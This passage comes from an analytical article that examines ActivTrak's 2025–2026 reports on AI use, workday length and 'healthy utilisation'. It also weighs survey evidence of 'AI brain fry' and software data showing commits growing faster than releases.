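| Underutilised | 22% | 18% |

Five points of the nine-point rise in healthy utilisation correspond to fewer people working far above their goal, which could well be good news. The other four correspond to fewer people falling far below it, and many of those who moved up may have become "healthy" by spending more time at their computers. AI users' extra healthy days could come from either change.

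Employers can also change the result without changing anyone's work, by changing the goal for productive hours. Suppose the goal is seven hours and the limit is 20% above it, or 8 hours 24 minutes. An employee who averages eight and a half productive hours is classed as overutilised. If her employer raises the goal to seven and a half hours, the limit becomes nine hours and she is classed as healthy.

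In July, ActivTrak's *Only 2% of Workforce Has Reached the Stage Where AI Transforms Workflows* (2026) described healthy utilisation as four to nine productive hours a day. Someone could go from five hours to eight and a half, a 70% increase, and that would still count as healthy utilisation.

The results for education show that the labels can differ greatly from how people feel. ActivTrak puts 64% of employees in education at risk of "disengagement", compared with 23% overall, and calls people at risk "chronically under-challenged". To meet the definition, someone only has to be underutilised for more than 75% of the year. A teacher who spends most of the day in front of a class would easily qualify, though few teachers would say they lack challenges.

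The fall in overutilisation is still useful evidence that AI did not add hours of computer work to most people's days. If it had, the share of employees far above their goals should have risen, unless employers also raised the goals. But overutilisation measures only hours, and a worker can be exhausted after six hours of work.

### Do AI users have longer days?

ActivTrak returned to the length of the workday on 29 October in *AI Users Have Workdays Up to 90 Minutes Longer Than Non-Users* (2026), which covered 9,140 knowledge workers at 467 companies between April and September. According to Sugue (2026), in *AI use lengthens workdays by up to 90 minutes, study*, AI users' workdays averaged 8.4 to 9.1 hours, compared with 7.6 hours for non-users. The difference is about 48 to 90 minutes.

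ActivTrak classed workers who spent less than 10 minutes a day on AI as light users, those who spent 10 to 45 minutes as regular users, and those who spent more than 45 minutes, in at least five sessions, as heavy users. Formal meetings took up 3% of heavy users' work time and 5% of non-users', or roughly 15 minutes a day compared with 23.

Mauch said that AI "contributes to longer workdays". Wilkins (2026) went further in *Employees Who Use AI End Up Working Vastly More Time Per Day*, writing that AI users put in up to 90 minutes more work and calling the 7.6 hours an "active workday". But these figures are for workday spans, as Patel (2026) points out in *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier*, so they include breaks.

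The study also compares different people, so it can't show that anyone's day became longer. Patel and Gil (2026) suggest in *AI Users Are Working Up to 90 Minutes Longer Every Day* that people who already work long hours may be more likely to adopt AI.

Part-time work alone could produce a gap of this size. If one in five non-users works four hours a day and the rest work eight and a half, the non-users average 7.6 hours. A group of AI users who all work eight and a half hours would then work 54 minutes longer on average, even if AI had no effect on anyone. In the detailed account, Sugue mentions no adjustment for part-time work, job or seniority.

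The other signs of strain in the October study are weaker than they sound:

- **After-hours work.** Heavy users did 18 minutes more of it a day than non-users. But Patel reports that it made up almost the same share of the workday for both groups, 32.3% and 31.9%. A third of the day is a surprisingly large share even for non-users, so many employers' recorded schedules may not match the hours that people actually keep.
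- **Switching between applications.** Heavy users switched 1.1 times an hour and non-users 0.95 times. This is about 15% more often, or one extra switch every six or seven hours.
- **Focus sessions.** Heavy users' sessions averaged 37.8 minutes, compared with 48.2 for light users. In the March report the average was 13 minutes, so ActivTrak must have defined a session differently.

Switching differed much more by type of tool. People whose AI was built into their main application switched 0.6 times an hour, while those who used AI in a browser switched 1.7 to 4.2 times. ActivTrak calls this a "swivel-chair tax", but some of the difference may reflect people's jobs. Software engineers were more likely to have built-in tools, and operations managers, who coordinate with many people, were more likely to use a browser.

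### Does heavy use shorten the day again?

Three months before the October study, ActivTrak argued nearly the opposite. Its July analysis of 120,620 workers compared people who used AI for drafting and routine tasks (Stage 2) with the 2,369 who had built it into their daily workflows (Stage 3). Stage 3 users' workdays averaged 6 hours 46 minutes, 19 minutes shorter than those of Stage 2 users. *Moving Beyond the Hype* (Altemus, 2026) presented this result under the heading "Deep integration drives shorter workdays."

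Together with the previous edition, this gives ActivTrak three comparisons between groups of workers:

| Published | Groups | Difference in average workday |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | AI users against non-users | 8 minutes longer |
| July 2026 | Stage 3 users against Stage 2 users | 19 minutes shorter |
| October 2026 | AI users against non-users | About 48 to 90 minutes longer |

The July and October results don't necessarily conflict. ActivTrak published no workday figure for non-users in July, so the July analysis shows only that the deepest users had shorter days than moderate users. The deepest users could still have had longer days than people without AI.

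The October figures may even show the same pattern. If the after-hours shares refer to the whole workday, as Patel describes them, they reveal roughly where heavy users fall in the 8.4 to 9.1 range:

1. Non-users spent 31.9% of 7.6 hours working after hours, or about 145 minutes.
2. Heavy users spent 18 minutes more, or about 163 minutes.
3. If 163 minutes was 32.3% of their workday, the workday lasted about 8.4 hours.

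The 9.1 hours would then be the figure for regular or light users. This also counts against the idea that each extra minute of AI use makes the day longer, because if that were so, heavy users should have had the longest days.

The workday lengths in the two studies are not comparable. Both studies include April to June 2026, yet Stage 2 users had a workday of about seven hours in July's figures, while every group of AI users in October's had at least 8.4 hours. July's figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. AI users averaged 6 hours 34 minutes of productive time, so if Stage 2 users were typical, they had only about half an hour a day for lunch, breaks and everything else. ActivTrak must have calculated the July workday in some other way. In the July release, ActivTrak sensibly warns readers not to compare its figures with those in its other publications, but this leaves customers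 with little basis for choosing between the company's two messages.

Altemus also reads too much into productive time, which measures time spent in work applications, not efficiency. AI users had 17 minutes more of it per day than non-users, and because this gap stayed about the same for three quarters, she concludes that the "efficiency gains are structural". We would also expect a steady gap if AI users had more computer-based jobs all along.

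Stage 3 users were about as likely as non-users to have healthy utilisation (69.4% against 69.2%), while Stage 2 users were more likely to (75%). Farris takes this as a reason for most employers to aim for moderate use. That might be good advice on cost grounds, but these percentages can't establish which level of AI use is best for people, because the healthy range is too wide and the groups are too different.

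The differences between AI users and non-users in the 2025 edition suggest a change in how people spend the day more than in how long it is. Between 2022 and 2024, AI users had 17 more minutes of collaboration a day than non-users and 8 more of multitasking, but 27 fewer of focus time. In total, they had two minutes less productive time, in a workday that was eight minutes longer.

The much larger gap in October 2026 might mean that AI has started to lengthen people's days as they use it more. It might also mean that the remaining non-users have become less typical. When about half of employees don't use AI, the non-users include plenty of ordinary office workers. As more of those workers adopt it, part-timers and people who rarely need a computer make up a larger share of those who remain.

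ActivTrak could answer much of this question by comparing adopters with people who adopted AI later, provided that both groups had the same jobs and contracted hours. It could use the same comparison for email.

### What workers say about strain

People can also find work more tiring without spending longer on it. An editor who used to write two articles a day might now check ten that AI has drafted. She works the same hours but makes many more decisions and gets fewer easy stretches.

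In a Boston Consulting Group study published in Harvard Business Review, researchers call this kind of exhaustion "AI brain fry". They use the term for mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity, according to Global News' *‘AI brain fry’ or ‘under-challenged’ workers?* (2026). Workers described difficulty focusing, slower decisions and headaches, and several had to walk away from their computers to recover.

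The share of workers who experienced it was 25.9% in marketing, 19.3% in human resources, and 16.7% in finance and accounting. Overseeing AI was the most draining way of using it. Workers who did a lot of this oversight had 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload.

This is better evidence of strain than anything in ActivTrak's data, because the researchers asked people how they felt. ActivTrak's reports would count a marketer with six and a half productive hours as healthy even if she had a headache. The study is also consistent with the Berkeley field study, in which some employees felt more stretched when they looked back on their work as a whole.

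However, people who oversee a lot of AI may have more demanding jobs to begin with, so the survey can't show that oversight caused all of the extra fatigue. Even in marketing, about three-quarters of workers did not report brain fry. The problem also seems to come from supervising AI closely, while most of the AI users in ActivTrak's full sample spent less than 1% of their hours in AI tools, so brain fry probably doesn't explain what happened to them.

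Hubstaff, which sells time-tracking software, commissioned a poll of 1,068 full-time American workers in computer-based jobs. In EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* (2026), 46% of the AI users said they had to handle more after they started using AI. That is direct evidence of heavier workloads, at least as workers see them. But only 26% said they put saved time into extra tasks, which is hard to reconcile with Mauch's view that freed capacity immediately goes into other work.

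Workers spend some of the saved time on things other than work. *Research shows workers are using AI to get away from their desks* (Royle, 2026) describes research by the video-call company Zoom in which workers gained about 30 minutes a day and used it for errands and exercise during working hours. An employee who goes to the gym at noon and answers messages at six has a longer workday by ActivTrak's definition, though she may be working less.

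### When activity grows faster than output

The clearest evidence on output again comes from software, where researchers can count both the activity and the finished products. Demirer and colleagues measured the 180% rise in coding activity by counting commits, which are saved sets of changes to code. The first of three generations of AI tools, which completes a line of code as the developer types, raised commits by 40%. Adding agents that work with the developer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%.

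Commits rose by 180%, but the gains shrank at each step towards a finished product, to 50% for the number of projects and 30% for releases. Developers were therefore making about 2.2 times as many commits for each release as before (2.8 ÷ 1.3), so commits alone would overstate the growth in output.

An email, like a commit, can be a necessary step towards a sale or a finished project, but nobody wants more emails for their own sake. If other office work follows the same pattern, email time could double with a much smaller increase in customers served or invoices paid. However, an AI agent can produce a commit while the developer is at lunch, so more commits don't always take more of her time. ActivTrak's email figure measures time, so if it is right and output barely grew, employers are paying for many more hours of email per sale.

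Releases are also an imperfect measure of output, since one release can contain far more than another. Demirer and colleagues therefore looked at four large app marketplaces and found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total app use. This suggests that the extra software hasn't added much value so far, although people have limited time for apps, and a better app can replace a worse one without raising total use. Similarly, the account manager could give her 12 customers much better service without selling them anything more.
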